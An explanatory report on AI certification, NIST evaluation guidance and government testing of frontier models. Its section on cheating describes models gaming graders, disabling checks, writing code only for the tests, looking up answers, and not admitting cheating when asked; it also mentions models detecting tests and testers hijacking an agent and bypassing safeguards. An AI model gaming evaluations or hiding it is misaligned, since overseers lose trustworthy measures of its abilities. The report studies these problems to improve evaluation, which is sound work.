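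According to the announcement, the certificate is for Anthropic's "AI management system". The announcement does not name a model or a product, and it refers readers to the company's Trust Center for the certificate itself. An Anthropic help page on commercial products, such as Claude for Work and the API, lists ISO/IEC 42001 among the company's credentials and sends users of the consumer plans to a different page. The certificate could still cover the consumer products, because its scope statement determines what it covers.

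A public register gives even less detail. The Cloud Security Alliance's *STAR Registry Listing for Anthropic, PBC* (2025) describes the standard in one sentence and gives 21 October 2025 as the date the entry was created or renewed. It lists no scope or findings. A reader could easily mistake that date for the certificate's, which is nine months earlier. The audit report would be more useful because it records what the auditors looked at and where they found weaknesses, but certifiers normally give it only to the client.

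Anthropic says the certified system includes policies for ethical and secure development, defined roles and oversight, measures to inform users, and "rigorous testing and monitoring to verify systems behave as intended". For the last item, an auditor checks that the company has a testing process and follows it. Schellman did not have to repeat the tests or decide whether Claude had behaved as intended.

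The certificate therefore doesn't support a claim that Claude gives no useful help with cyberattacks. It also doesn't show how often Claude states falsehoods or how well its safeguards hold up against a determined user. Anthropic may have good evidence on all of these, but a customer would have to find it in the company's test reports. Anthropic's announcement is mostly careful on this point, describing the certificate as independent validation that the company has a framework for identifying and reducing risks. But Anthropic also hopes the certificate offers further assurance of its "strong commitment to AI safety", which is harder for an auditor to verify.

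The certificate is not tied to a model version. Anthropic has released several generations of Claude since January 2025, and the same certificate can remain valid through all of them if the company passes its surveillance audits. This is reasonable because the certificate covers how the company works, and it saves the company from recertifying every few months. But a customer can't use the certificate to tell whether the newest model is safer than the one before.

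Amazon's cloud company, AWS, gives a more specific scope. Its November 2024 certificate covers four services, including Textract, which reads text from scanned documents, and Bedrock, through which customers use models from several developers. AWS reports that its first surveillance audit, in November 2025, ended with no findings, meaning the auditors found no failure to meet the standard in what they examined. The audit didn't produce an error rate, so a customer can't learn from it how often Textract misreads handwriting.

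### What it would take to certify a model

Certifying a model itself would take an accredited testing laboratory (ISO/IEC 17025) and an accredited product certifier (ISO/IEC 17065). For the cyberattack claim, they would give a customer a test report on one version of a model and a certificate that the version met a stated limit.

A laboratory would need a test method that stays stable long enough for others to repeat it. Two laboratories that test the same steel pipe should get nearly the same result, but their results for the same language model can differ widely if one of them writes better prompts or gives the model better tools. The method would have to fix the prompts and tools, or at least require a minimum level of effort on them. It would also have to keep the tasks secret or replace them regularly.

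A product certifier would need a pass threshold. Suppose the limit is five attack tasks out of fifty, and the model completes four. On another run it might complete six. ISO/IEC 17025 requires a laboratory that declares a pass to say how it takes this uncertainty into account. Someone outside the laboratory also has to set and justify the limit, because it depends on how much harm society will accept.

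Finally, the certifier would need a rule for re-testing after updates. A developer can change the model's parameters, the filters around it or the hidden instructions it receives without changing the product's name. No developer could keep a certificate that every small change cancelled, but without any re-testing the certificate would soon describe a version that is no longer sold. A workable rule might require developers to report every change, with a full test for new parameters and a shorter one for new filters.

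ISO and IEC are writing guidance, ISO/IEC 42007, for people who design conformity assessment schemes for AI. An early draft, ISO's *High-level framework and guidance for the development of conformity assessment schemes* (2024), leaves much to be settled. It lists 25 properties that a scheme might cover, from accuracy and robustness to truthfulness and "trustworthiness". Some early readers objected that assessing all of them would take too long. The drafters replied that each scheme could select a few, and that they would probably have to drop any property that nobody could describe in a measurable way. The draft also plans a clause on vulnerabilities, patches and updates, and raises the question of whether assessment should happen once or continuously.

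The guidance is now further along. *ISO/IEC DIS 42007* (2026), a catalogue entry from DIN, the German standards body, lists an August 2026 draft that was open for public comment until 3 November. The guidance will help scheme designers ask the right questions, but they will still have to find test methods and thresholds elsewhere.

Certifiers have started with narrower systems. BSI has obtained accreditation to assess high-risk biometric systems under the EU's AI Act, including those that identify people at a distance. Biometric systems suit certification because a tester can count how often a system matches the wrong face, and engineers have used such error rates for decades. Singal (2026) reports in *BSI launches AI assurance schemes spanning biometrics, LLMs and risk management* that BSI's October 2026 schemes also include one for the performance of large language models.

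In Germany, the TÜV organisations, best known for inspecting cars, will begin a joint AI certification programme in 2027. *TÜV startet 2027 gemeinsames KI-Zertifizierungsprogramm* (Hesse, 2026) describes its three options. A basic check covers quality and safety requirements for systems outside the high-risk category. The middle option uses documents and site visits to examine the risks of a particular use. The most demanding option adds tests of selected properties, such as how well the system handles unexpected inputs. The pilot partners included the police of Baden-Württemberg and the company CoPilot Pflege.

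TÜV-Verband's *TÜV-Organisationen bringen KI-Zertifizierung in den Regelbetrieb* stresses that the programme certifies systems for a specific use, which makes testing much easier. A tester can collect typical questions about care for the elderly, agree with specialists on acceptable answers, and repeat the test after an update. Nobody can do the same for everything people might ask a general-purpose model to do. TÜV-Verband's *Frontier-KI sicher gestalten* calls for independent testing of frontier AI and for building up the competence to carry it out, so the TÜV organisations don't regard this as a solved problem either.

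### How good the audits are

There is little direct evidence on the quality of AI audits. Ideally, researchers would send several auditors to the same company, or give them records with known faults, and compare what they found. The most useful official account is the UK government's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025), which draws on market analysis and meetings with auditors, regulators and industry. It concludes that the quality of the AI assurance goods and services on the British market is "currently unclear".

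The roadmap gives several reasons. Some people hold certificates of competence in AI assurance, but customers find it hard to judge what these are worth, and no UKAS-accredited organisation issues them. The technical standards that auditors might apply are still developing. The roadmap also cites a World Privacy Forum report suggesting that up to 38% of AI governance tools may use metrics that could cause harm, though this figure doesn't measure how often auditors reach the wrong conclusion.

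Auditors also struggle to get the access they need. Depending on the service, they may need anything from a few documents to full access to a model's inner workings. Clients often withhold information because they fear losing trade secrets or have never organised their records. One technical solution is a secure environment where auditors can run tests without taking away the model or the data. The UK's AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the non-profit OpenMined have piloted this for evaluations.

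The AI assurance market is nevertheless growing. The roadmap values it at £1.01 billion in 2024, with more than 524 companies and about 12,500 employees, and says it could reach £18.8 billion by 2035 if barriers to AI adoption fall. But it also estimates that there are 161 UK-based assurance firms and says that third-party assurance firms form a relatively small part of the market, so much of the £1.01 billion does not pay for independent checks.

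The government considered three ways to raise quality: supporting professional certificates for individual auditors, certifying particular processes such as bias audits, and relying on accreditation of firms. It chose to start with individual auditors because it thought the market too immature for the other two. Certifying a process could suggest a consensus that doesn't exist and make it harder for auditors to change their methods as they learned more. The roadmap also cites the Common Criteria, a long-established scheme for certifying the security of IT products, where certification takes six months to a year on average. A developer might replace its model before the certificate arrived. The roadmap does not cover the certification of AI products.

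The first follow-up came in June 2026, when the government and BCS, the British professional body for computing, launched an AI assurance consortium. In its first year, the consortium is to write a voluntary code of ethics, describe the skills that assurance work requires, and map the information that auditors need from clients. *DSIT's AI Assurance Roadmap Takes its Next Step* (2026), a statement from techUK, the trade association that leads the consortium's industry group, says that demand for assurance exists but "the profession to deliver it credibly does not yet". This admission is somewhat more credible because techUK's members would gain from a larger market.

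The roadmap promised an £11 million fund for new assurance methods, and the National Physical Laboratory, Britain's measurement institute, now runs a Centre for AI Measurement as part of it. The centre's call for evidence, which closed on 9 October, will help it decide which testing problems to take on first (Crick, 2026, *Have your say on AI testing and assurance in the UK*). This work could eventually supply the methods that accredited laboratories lack. In Germany, the Federal Office for Information Security is working on the audit criteria instead. It published a draft framework for assessing AI systems in July 2026, according to usd's *A5* (2026).

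### The charge of false comfort

Critics worry that people will take a management system certificate as proof that a product is safe, as has happened outside AI. The French company PIP filled breast implants with industrial silicone while the German certifier TÜV Rheinland was auditing its quality system. In 2017 the EU Court of Justice held in the *Schmitt* case that such a certifier had no general duty to examine the devices or make unannounced visits, although it had to act if evidence suggested a problem. A patient who saw the certification mark would probably have assumed that someone had examined the implants.

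The public may be ready to make the same assumption about AI. In a survey of 1,009 people for the TÜV association, reported by Hesse, 55% said they would most trust independent testing organisations to check AI for safety, and only 6% chose the manufacturers. The association's members sell such checks, so it has an interest in the result, but the gap is large. A company can gain a lot of trust from an outside certificate even if customers don't know what the certifier checked.

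The people who write the standards also disagree about whether certification should rely on management systems. In the notes to the 2024 draft on certification schemes, ISO records the view that schemes should not rely on them at all, because a company sets its own objectives and assesses its own risks, so its system may fall short of what others would accept. On this view, certifiers should concentrate on the AI system itself. Other participants thought that certifying both the AI system and the organisation behind it would provide the strongest basis for trust.

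They argue that customers need evidence about a developer's management before they can rely on a test result. Suppose an excellent laboratory finds that a model completes none of the fifty attack tasks. A customer can rely on this result only if the developer can show that it sells the same version, that it will repeat the test after changes, and that someone has the authority to stop a release when the result is bad. An auditor can check these management practices. According to the draft's notes, many older product certification schemes already assess the manufacturer's management system.

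This is a good reason to audit management, but an audit can't replace a test. A customer can learn from reliable records which test the developer ran and on which version, but still has to know whether the test was any good. To prevent confusion between the two, ISO/IEC 17021-1, which sets rules for certifiers, does not allow a company to put a management system mark on a product or on a laboratory test report. But AI products have no packaging, and a badge on a company's website can easily give the impression that the product itself has been certified.

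The charge is therefore strongest when a company answers a question about its model's behaviour with the certificate. A bank choosing a model can reasonably prefer a certified developer, because that developer is more likely to have its records in order. The bank should then ask for the scope statement, the list of controls the developer left out, and the test report for the version it plans to buy.

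## How NIST guidance turns test scores into evidence

Suppose the bank gets the test report and reads that the model completed four of fifty attack tasks. The bank still has to find out whether those tasks are a suitable test of the developer's claim, whether the model solved them in the intended way, and how much the result might change with fifty other tasks. NIST has written four voluntary guidance documents that address these questions.

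| Document | Step of the evaluation | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| AI 800-2 | Choosing, running and reporting automated benchmarks | Draft of 30 January 2026; comments closed on 31 March |
| AI 800-3 | Analysing the scores statistically | Published on 19 February 2026 |
| SP 2400-801 | Measuring how much a model helps people (uplift) | Draft of 24 November 2026; comments open until 22 February 2027 |
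| AI 800-4 | Monitoring the system after release | Published in March 2026 |

### Choosing and running a benchmark

An automated benchmark is a fixed set of tasks that a computer program scores. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* introduces AI 800-2 as preliminary advice for the technical staff who run such tests. The advice draws partly on the NIST centre's experience of testing frontier models with American developers. AI 800-2 seems to have remained a draft for some time, because NAAIMES (2026), an international network of government AI institutes, still linked to the draft version in its guide in July.

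NIST advises evaluators to decide what they want to learn before choosing a benchmark. For the cyberattack claim, they might want to measure the model's average performance or the best performance an attacker could get from it. If the model's average success rate on a certain attack is 10%, an attacker who can try ten times has a 65% chance of succeeding at least once. NIST's draft mentions measuring best- or worst-case behaviour as an emerging practice for high-stakes assessments.

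The benchmark then has to fit the objective. Hacking puzzles can show whether a model completes attacks on its own, but they reveal little about whether it helps a beginner carry them out. NIST accepts that automated benchmarks can't meet every objective, and recommends them mainly as a common tool, useful when time, expertise or money is short.

Next, the evaluators write a protocol, which specifies details such as the prompts, the tools and the number of attempts. NIST wants them to consider whether results are comparable between models, whether they apply outside the test, what the test costs, and whether the model can perform at its best. These aims often conflict. Giving every model the same prompt makes comparison simpler, but a prompt that suits one model may hold another back. Evaluators can check how much this matters by rerunning the test with different prompts, which raises the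 cost.

Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) argues that the draft concentrates too much on accuracy. The researchers had tested 14 frontier models in more than 500 benchmark runs, and found that the same agent (a model that uses tools over many steps) often produced different outcomes on the same task. Suppose a bank tests two agents, and each completes 70 of 100 customer requests. If one always fails on the same 30, the bank can send those to its staff, but if the other fails on a different 30 each time, the bank has to check everything it does. The researchers ran each task five times to distinguish these cases, and want NIST to treat repeated runs as a basic requirement.

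They also found that reliability improved only slightly in models released between early 2024 and late 2025, while accuracy rose steadily. Their argument is strongest for agents that act without supervision. It applies less well to the cyberattack claim, because an attacker may not care that a model fails nine times if the tenth attempt works.

Evaluators should look for faults in the test itself before they analyse the results. In τ-bench, a benchmark of customer service tasks, the Princeton researchers found mistakes in the grading. An agent could solve a task, say it was confident, and lose points for both the answer and its confidence. When the researchers kept only tasks with verified grading, the agents' ability to predict their own failures improved in almost every case.

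### When a model cheats

A model can also get a high score without doing what the evaluators meant to test. In late 2025 the NIST centre, then called CAISI, searched its own past evaluations for such cases. *Cheating On AI Agent Evaluations*, by Hamin and Edelman, describes two kinds: "solution contamination", where the model finds information that improperly reveals the answer, and "grader gaming", where it satisfies the automatic scoring program without completing the intended task. The paper defines cheating by the evaluator's intent, so the term applies even if nobody told the model that the shortcut was forbidden.

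The centre had too many transcripts for people to read. NIST's *Using transcript review tools to find cheating at scale* (2025) explains that staff gave each transcript to three AI reviewers, with a list of known tricks and, where available, the intended solution. Each reviewer rated, from 1 to 10, its confidence that the model had cheated, and the tool reported cases with an average of at least 5. People then checked every successful case. The AI reviewers may have missed some cheating, so the rates in the table are lower bounds.

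| Benchmark | Intended task | What models did instead | Share of runs solved this way |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cybench | Solve challenges from hacking competitions | Found answers or walkthroughs online | 0.3% |
| SWE-bench Verified | Fix real bugs in open-source software | Looked up a newer version with the fix | 0.1% |
| SWE-bench Verified | Fix real bugs in open-source software | Disabled a check or wrote code only for the tests | 0.2% |
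| CVE-Bench (internal version) | Exploit a specified software vulnerability | Crashed the server in some other way | 4.8% |

On CVE-Bench, for example, GPT-4o was supposed to exploit a vulnerability by crafting a request that would send a server into an infinite loop. Instead, it sent the server an endless stream of random data. The server stopped responding, so the scoring program counted a success, even though overloading a server is a much more basic skill than exploiting the vulnerability.

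Most of the rates are low, but an average can hide a larger effect on one model. NIST's *Examples of cheating in CAISI's agent evaluations* attributes all the cases of disabled checks and test-specific code to o4-mini, which passed 5 of 498 SWE-bench tasks this way. That raised its score by one percentage point, while the other four models gained nothing. A one-point gain can move a model above a closely matched one that did not cheat.

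The effect is greater where genuine success is rare. If a model appears to succeed in 20% of runs on CVE-Bench and cheating accounts for 4.8 percentage points, its genuine rate is 15.2%, about a quarter lower. Other evaluators have also seen scores fall substantially after closing loopholes. Scale AI saw performance fall by about 15% after it blocked access to a website that hosts many benchmarks, according to NIST's *Background* to the study. *CVE-Bench v2.0*, by ddkang, reports that agents succeeded less often after the benchmark's developers fixed two major faults.

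Unsuccessful attempts were much more common in the centre's logs. Every model tried to guess the secret answer to at least one Cybench challenge, and some did so in most of their attempts, but none guessed correctly. In July 2026 CyberScoop reported that the UK's AI Security Institute had tested several newer OpenAI and Anthropic models on hacking challenges and found that all of them attempted to cheat. The models did not reliably disclose this when asked, so reading the transcript is a better check than asking the model.

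The centre changed its own tests in response. According to NIST's *Practices for detecting and preventing evaluation cheating*, it now plans to run coding tests offline, and to let models in cyber tests install software and visit only approved websites. It also rewrote an earlier CVE-Bench prompt that told models to use only the material provided, though a human researcher would normally download the program's source code. The new prompt lets models do so but forbids looking up finished exploits, and warns that crashing the server by another route counts as a failure.

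These fixes involve a judgement about what the test is for. Real attackers have the internet, so a test without it may underestimate how dangerous a model is. But a model with full access may copy an answer that exists only because the task came from an old competition. The centre's compromise seems reasonable for comparing models. An evaluator who wants to know the most an attacker could do might run the test both ways and report both scores.

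### Accuracy on the test and beyond it

Once the invalid successes are removed, the evaluators can use the score to estimate two different things. NIST's *New Report*, a summary of AI 800-3, separates "benchmark accuracy", how well the model does on these particular questions, from "generalized accuracy", how well it would do on the wider class of similar questions. The bank mostly wants to know the second, because its attackers won't be limited to the evaluators' fifty tasks.

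An invented example shows why the distinction matters. A benchmark has 100 questions. The model always answers 70 correctly, always gets 10 wrong, and has a 50% chance on each of the other 20. Its benchmark accuracy is exactly 80%, because on average it answers 70 plus half of 20 correctly. The evaluators see only the results of their runs, and in a single run the model might get 77 or 83 by luck.

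Evaluators express this uncertainty with a confidence interval, a range around the estimate. If they repeated the whole procedure many times, about 95% of their 95% intervals should contain the true value. Such an interval usually extends about two standard errors either side of the estimate, where the standard error is the typical size of the chance variation.

In the example, only the 20 uncertain questions vary between runs. After one run, the interval for benchmark accuracy extends about 4 points either side of the score, or from 76% to 84% if the model scores 80%. If the evaluators run every question ten times and average the results, the interval shrinks to between 1 and 2 points either side.

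For generalized accuracy, the evaluators treat the 100 questions as a sample from a much larger set, so they also have to allow for chance in which questions were included. After one run, the interval is about 72% to 88%. Running every question ten times only narrows it to about 73% to 87%, because repeating old questions can't show how the model would do on new ones. The evaluators need more questions to get a much narrower interval.

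Suppose a second model averages 84% over ten runs and has the same number of uncertain questions. It is almost certainly better on this benchmark, but its interval for the wider class is about 78% to 90%, which overlaps heavily with the first model's. In real data, NIST also found pairs of models that differed significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy. Overlapping intervals don't prove that two models are equal, and an analyst can learn more by comparing them question by question.

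According to NIST, evaluators often report a single accuracy figure without saying whether they mean benchmark accuracy or generalized accuracy. A common shortcut bases the confidence interval around the average score on the standard deviation of the results divided by the square root of the number of questions. The interval is valid for generalized accuracy but too wide for benchmark accuracy, so a real difference on the test can look like chance.

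For the cyberattack claim, four successes in fifty tasks give an estimated success rate of 8% for the wider class of attacks, with an interval of roughly 3% to 19%. Even a model that completes none of the fifty could have a true success rate of up to about 7%. These ranges assume that the tasks resemble a random sample of real attacks. If the tasks all come from student hacking competitions, the uncertainty is greater than these ranges indicate.

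### Ability and difficulty

A plain average also gives easy and hard questions the same weight. AI 800-3 demonstrates an alternative, the generalized linear mixed model. The method is established in other fields, but few AI evaluators use it. It estimates each AI system's ability and each question's difficulty together, from the pattern of right and wrong answers.

The basic idea comes from item-response theory, which psychologists developed for exams. In its simplest form:

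P(success) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(ability − difficulty)))

If a model's ability equals a question's difficulty, the model has a 50% chance of success. If its ability is one unit higher, the chance is about 73%, and if it is one unit lower, about 27%. Each extra unit of ability multiplies the odds of success (the chance of success divided by the chance of failure) by about 2.7, whatever the difficulty of the question.

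Units of this size mean little to most readers, so evaluators can convert them into points on a scale like the one for chess ratings. On that scale, a 400-point lead multiplies the odds of success by ten. A 200-point lead is half of 400, so it multiplies the odds by the square root of ten, about 3.2. If the weaker model succeeds at a task half the time, its odds are 1 to 1, and a model with a 200-point lead has odds of 3.2 to 1, a success rate of about 76%.

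The same lead makes less difference to the percentage on very easy or very hard tasks:

| Weaker model's success rate | Success rate with a 200-point lead |
|---|---|
| 1% | 3% |
| 10% | 26% |
| 50% | 76% |
| 90% | 97% |

For a safety claim, the top rows probably matter most. A rise from 1% to 3% would hardly show on a leaderboard, but an attacker who can repeat the attempt would need about a third as many tries.

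NIST tried the statistical method on 22 language models and three common benchmarks. The method's estimates of generalized accuracy were close to the plain averages, but with narrower intervals. It also showed that the chemistry questions in GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, were especially hard for the models. The question writers' difficulty labels were only weakly related to how hard the questions were for the models. Either different questions are hard for people and models, or the labels are wrong even for people.

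In another case, a set of models averaged about 83% on two groups of tasks, word problems about tables and logical arguments to check. The models were fairly consistent on each table problem, but did much better on some than on others. On the logic problems, they were more likely to give different answers to the same question. A user could avoid the kinds of table the models handle badly, but would have to double-check every logic answer.

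The extra precision depends on extra assumptions. The simple formula above represents each AI system's ability as a single number, so it fits badly if one model is better at finding weak points and another at writing malicious code. Each model's rating would then depend on how many tasks of each sort the benchmark contained. NIST says that evaluators can check some of the assumptions against the data, and asks them to disclose which ones they made. This disclosure is useful because readers cannot spot the problem from a rating alone.

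### Reporting the result

The last part of AI 800-2 covers what evaluators should report to others. ExecutiveGov's *NIST Seeks Public Input on Draft Best Practices* highlights the advice to report confidence intervals or standard errors and to avoid claims that go beyond the evidence. NIST also suggests considering results for individual tasks as well as averages, and lists releasing transcripts as an emerging practice.

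A report on the cyberattack claim might therefore read: "In one run, with filters switched off and access to approved websites, the March version completed 4 of 50 tasks (8%; 95% interval for similar tasks, 3% to 19%)." This is harder to use in marketing than "gives no useful help", but the bank can see what the testers did and which version they tested.

Transcripts let outsiders look for mistakes that the evaluators missed. After users of SWE-bench Verified found that agents could see future fixes in a project's history, they could check the published transcripts to see how much this had affected the leaderboard. In τ-bench transcripts, the Princeton researchers found that wrong charges and refunds were the most common violation for every model, which could not be learned from the accuracy scores. Evaluators who have to keep some tasks secret can still publish transcripts for a sample,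 or at least describe their settings and how they checked for cheating.

### Measuring help to people

Even a careful benchmark report wouldn't show whether the model gives "useful help", because the benchmark doesn't test people using the model. A model that fails to complete an attack alone may still explain the difficult step to a beginner. A beginner may also get no useful help from a model that completes attacks in a laboratory, because they don't know what to ask for.

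Uplift studies address this by comparing people who have the model with people who don't. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026) announced SP 2400-801, the draft guidance on these studies. It is the newest and least settled of the four documents.

The simplest design is a randomised trial. Suppose evaluators recruit 100 beginners and randomly assign them to two groups of 50. Everyone gets a week, a practice network to attack and a search engine, and one group also gets the model. Twelve people (24%) succeed with the model and five (10%) succeed without it. The estimated uplift is 14 percentage points.

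The 95% interval for that difference runs from just below zero to about 28 points. The result is therefore consistent with the model making no difference, but also with it nearly quadrupling the success rate. With 200 people in each group and the same rates, the interval would be about 7 to 21 points, which would be clear evidence of uplift. But the evaluators would have to recruit 400 people and supervise them for a week, which costs far more than running a benchmark 400 times.

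A small study that finds "no significant uplift" is weak evidence of safety. Evaluators can also accidentally underestimate uplift, for instance if participants get no practice with the model or if people in the control group secretly use a different chatbot.

The choice of comparison matters just as much. NAAIMES defines uplift studies against a "status quo" baseline. If the status quo includes last year's models, each new model may show only a small uplift over the one before, while the total help available to a beginner grows every year. A developer deciding whether one release increases the danger can reasonably use the status quo baseline. A government that wants to know how dangerous beginners have become should also compare beginners who have AI with people who don't.

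### Monitoring after release

Evaluators run all these tests under controlled conditions, and the model may behave differently once customers have it. Users phrase their requests in unexpected ways, and companies connect the model to their own tools and data. Some models have also detected that they were being tested, so they may act differently in real use.

Rao, Keller and colleagues (2026), in *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems*, examine what happens after release. This is AI 800-4, and it contains a survey of problems where a reader might expect instructions. The team held three workshops with about 200 outside experts and staff from more than ten federal agencies, and reviewed 87 papers. It sorted what people monitor into six categories:

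- functionality: whether the system still works as intended
- operations: whether the service stays available and consistent
- human factors: whether people understand the system and get good results from it
- security: whether attackers can break or misuse it
- compliance: whether it follows laws and other rules
- large-scale impacts: whether its wider effects are good for people

The bank would need most of these for a customer service agent. For the cyberattack claim, security monitoring matters most. A developer could look for accounts that repeatedly ask about breaking into networks and compare what they achieve with what the earlier tests predicted. If the tests suggested that beginners get no help but the developer then finds beginners carrying out attacks, it should distrust the tests.

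In practice, much of this information is hard to get. A company that runs the model for its own customers may not tell the developer how those customers use it. The company's activity logs may contain personal data that it can't legally share, and its staff may use AI tools on private accounts that it can't see. The developer of an open-weight model can't observe the copies that people run on their own computers.

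There is also little agreement on what to measure. One workshop participant complained that "it's often unclear what exactly to monitor and how". Public databases of AI incidents use different criteria, and participants thought reporting depended too much on which cases reached the news. Companies under pressure to release products quickly may also see monitoring as an administrative burden. Human factors came up more among workshop participants than in the papers, so researchers may be neglecting a subject that practitioners worry about.

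The most common request in the report is for more guidance on methods, including field studies and incident monitoring. NIST has thus documented demand for a monitoring standard but has not yet supplied one. A buyer can use the six categories as a contract checklist, but would have to write the measures and reporting deadlines itself.

### What score is acceptable

The bank can't use better statistics to decide which capabilities to worry about. Even if the fifty attack tasks are excellent, they may have nothing to do with whether the model gives customers bad advice or helps fraudsters impersonate them. NIST's *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (2026), an August draft on planning evaluations, acknowledges that requirements and methods vary widely between uses. Before testing, someone has to choose which harms to consider, and that choice will depend on the harms they face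 themselves.

They will also disagree about the pass mark. Princeton University points to aviation, where systems must meet stricter reliability targets if their failure would be more serious, and suggests that AI thresholds could inform deployment decisions in a similar way. The comparison supports having thresholds but doesn't show where to set them. Aircraft engineers have long records of failures and accidents, whereas NIST still lists basic questions about AI as open, including how far results apply beyond the test and whether tests before release predict what happens afterwards. The NAAIMES guide excludes the interpretation of results from its scope.

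A strict limit on help with cyberattacks also hinders the people who defend networks, since they use many of the same skills. A government might accept a somewhat higher risk to give defenders a better tool, while a hospital with old computers might not, without either making a statistical mistake.

Even after everyone agrees on a limit, they have to decide who bears the burden of proof. Suppose the limit is 10% on the wider class of attacks and the test has fifty tasks. If only the score has to stay within the limit, the model passes if it completes up to five tasks. If the developer has to show that the whole 95% interval lies below 10%, the model passes only if it completes none, because a single success pushes the top of the interval above the limit. If a regulator can block the model only when the whole interval lies above 10%, the model can complete up to nine tasks and still go on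 sale.

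## How a standards agency tests AI models itself

The NIST centre evaluates American companies' frontier models, often before release, and publishes reports on some open-weight models. The companies take part voluntarily, so the centre depends on them to provide access and to make any improvements that follow.

### What the developers agreed to

In August 2024 CAISI, then called the US AI Safety Institute, announced research and testing agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic. It later renegotiated them to reflect the Trump administration's priorities, according to MeriTalk, a news site on government technology. On 5 May 2026 CAISI announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI as well. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* outlines the terms, but the agency later removed this announcement from its website.

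Under the agreements, the centre can test a model before its public release and continue studying it afterwards. Early testing gives the developer time to fix a problem before anyone exploits it, though the developer may also change the model in other ways before launch.

Developers often give the centre versions of their models with safeguards reduced or removed. A model is usually trained to refuse some requests, and the developer usually runs filters around it that block dangerous conversations. Testing with both safeguards in place shows what an ordinary customer can get from the model. That result could soon be out of date if someone finds a way past the filters, so the centre also wants to know what the model can do without them.

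The agreements also allow testing in classified environments. A realistic test of whether a model can help someone build a nuclear weapon, for example, would need classified questions and answers, so a private laboratory could hardly write one. Nextgov/FCW's *Commerce AI center will evaluate Google Deepmind, Microsoft and xAI models* quotes support from the Business Software Alliance, an industry group that wants the federal government to lead frontier testing and praised the work for being voluntary.

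Evaluators from other parts of government can take part in the tests. They also give regular feedback through the centre's TRAINS Taskforce (Testing Risks of AI for National Security), a group of experts from several agencies. Measurement specialists can calculate how often a model answers questions about a pathogen correctly, but they need a weapons expert to judge whether the answers would save an attacker any time.

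The centre shares its findings with the developer, which decides what to change. NIST describes the intended result as "voluntary product improvements". The government also learns what the models can do and how American companies compare with foreign ones.

### What the developers fixed

In September 2025, OpenAI reported that CAISI had found two security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, a product that operates a web browser and other software for its user. CAISI's testers combined the flaws with an attack that hijacked the agent, which let them control the computer it was using and impersonate the user on other websites. The attack worked about half the time. OpenAI said it fixed the flaws within one business day.

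Anthropic reported that testers from CAISI and the UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) had found several ways around its safeguards. One disguised harmful requests so effectively that Anthropic redesigned part of its filtering system instead of patching a single fault. UK AISI published its own post that month on its work with the two companies.

The companies that gave these accounts benefit from appearing cooperative, and they chose which fixes to describe. Even so, OpenAI's example is good evidence that outside testers can help. Finding the attack took people who understood both ordinary software security and the weaknesses of AI agents, and a benchmark with a fixed list of tasks would probably have missed it.

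The newer agreements have produced less detail so far. Microsoft's *Advancing AI evaluation with the Center for AI Standards (US) and Innovation* describes plans to develop shared datasets and procedures with NIST for adversarial testing, which looks for unexpected behaviour and ways to misuse a model. Microsoft promises to apply the lessons to its products but names no flaw that the centre has found in them.

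By 5 May 2026 CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of advanced models that were still unreleased. NIST's list of the centre's publications includes only a handful of reports on named models, so outsiders cannot check most of the work or learn how often it led to a fix.

### The joint test of Kimi K3

The published reports show how the centre works when it does name a model. The Chinese company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026 and planned to let anyone download its parameters by 27 July. UK AISI and CAISI tested the model's hacking skills together and published their results on 23 July, four days before the planned release of the parameters. They updated the page on 12 August.

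*UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) uses two main tests. One is ExploitBench, a public benchmark from Carnegie Mellon University that contains 41 recent vulnerabilities in V8, the software that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. The model has to turn each vulnerability into a working attack, but it can earn credit for intermediate achievements, such as crashing the program or gaining the ability to read and change its memory. The most serious achievement is arbitrary code execution, which lets an attacker run any program on the target.

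Kimi K3 scored 32%, against 24% for GLM-5.2, which had been the most cyber-capable open-weight model in June. The score is the share of possible achievements a model earned, including those for partial progress towards an attack. Kimi K3 reached arbitrary code execution on none of the 41 vulnerabilities, while the most capable models reached it on 20 on average.

To find the top of the 95% interval for zero successes, an analyst can ask how high the true success rate *p* could be before 41 failures in a row became very unlikely, with a probability of only 2.5%:

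(1 − p)^41 = 0.025, so p = 1 − 0.025^(1/41) ≈ 8.6%

The interval therefore runs from 0 to about 8.6%, far below the 49% average of the strongest models. But all 41 tasks involve one heavily defended program, so Kimi K3 might do better against software that fewer experts have checked.

The other test, "The Last Ones", is a cyber range, a simulated network built for practising attacks. It has about 20 machines and 32 steps, and an expert would need roughly 20 hours to complete it. The agent starts with access to the network and must complete the steps in order. On average, Kimi K3 reached step 17, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and step 28.5 for the most capable American models.

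It completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts. If the average covers the same ten attempts, the other nine ended around step 15 on average. The 95% interval for the completion rate runs from about 0.3% to 44.5%. An attacker who tried ten times would have a 2 or 3% chance of succeeding at least once if the true rate were at the bottom of that range, and would almost certainly succeed if it were at the top.

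The two strongest models finished in six and seven of ten attempts. The confidence interval for seven out of ten is about 35% to 93%, which overlaps with Kimi K3's, so the completion rates alone are fairly weak evidence of the size of the gap. The average number of steps and the ExploitBench results make the case for a gap much stronger.

UK AISI and CAISI caution that the simulated network has no defenders or security tools, and that the agent faces no penalty for setting off alarms. The designers also made sure that a route through the network exists. The institutes conclude that Kimi K3 can attack small, weakly defended company systems by itself if someone directs it to and gives it a way in. They could run only some of their tests because of how Moonshot hosted the model. Their estimate of its overall hacking ability comes from ExploitBench alone, so it has a wider margin of error than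 the estimates for other models.

Each attempt on the network also had a limit of 100 million tokens, the pieces of text that a model reads and writes. In separate work, UK AISI found that raising such limits changes how capable a model appears. An attacker with more money might therefore get further than the testers did.

GLM-5.2's ExploitBench score of 24% also needs some caution, because CAISI reported 21.4% two weeks earlier, with a standard error of about 0.9 points. The difference is almost three standard errors, so it is unlikely to be due to chance, but the later report doesn't explain it. Kimi K3 comes out ahead with either figure, but the difference is still a good reason to compare scores within a report before comparing them between reports.

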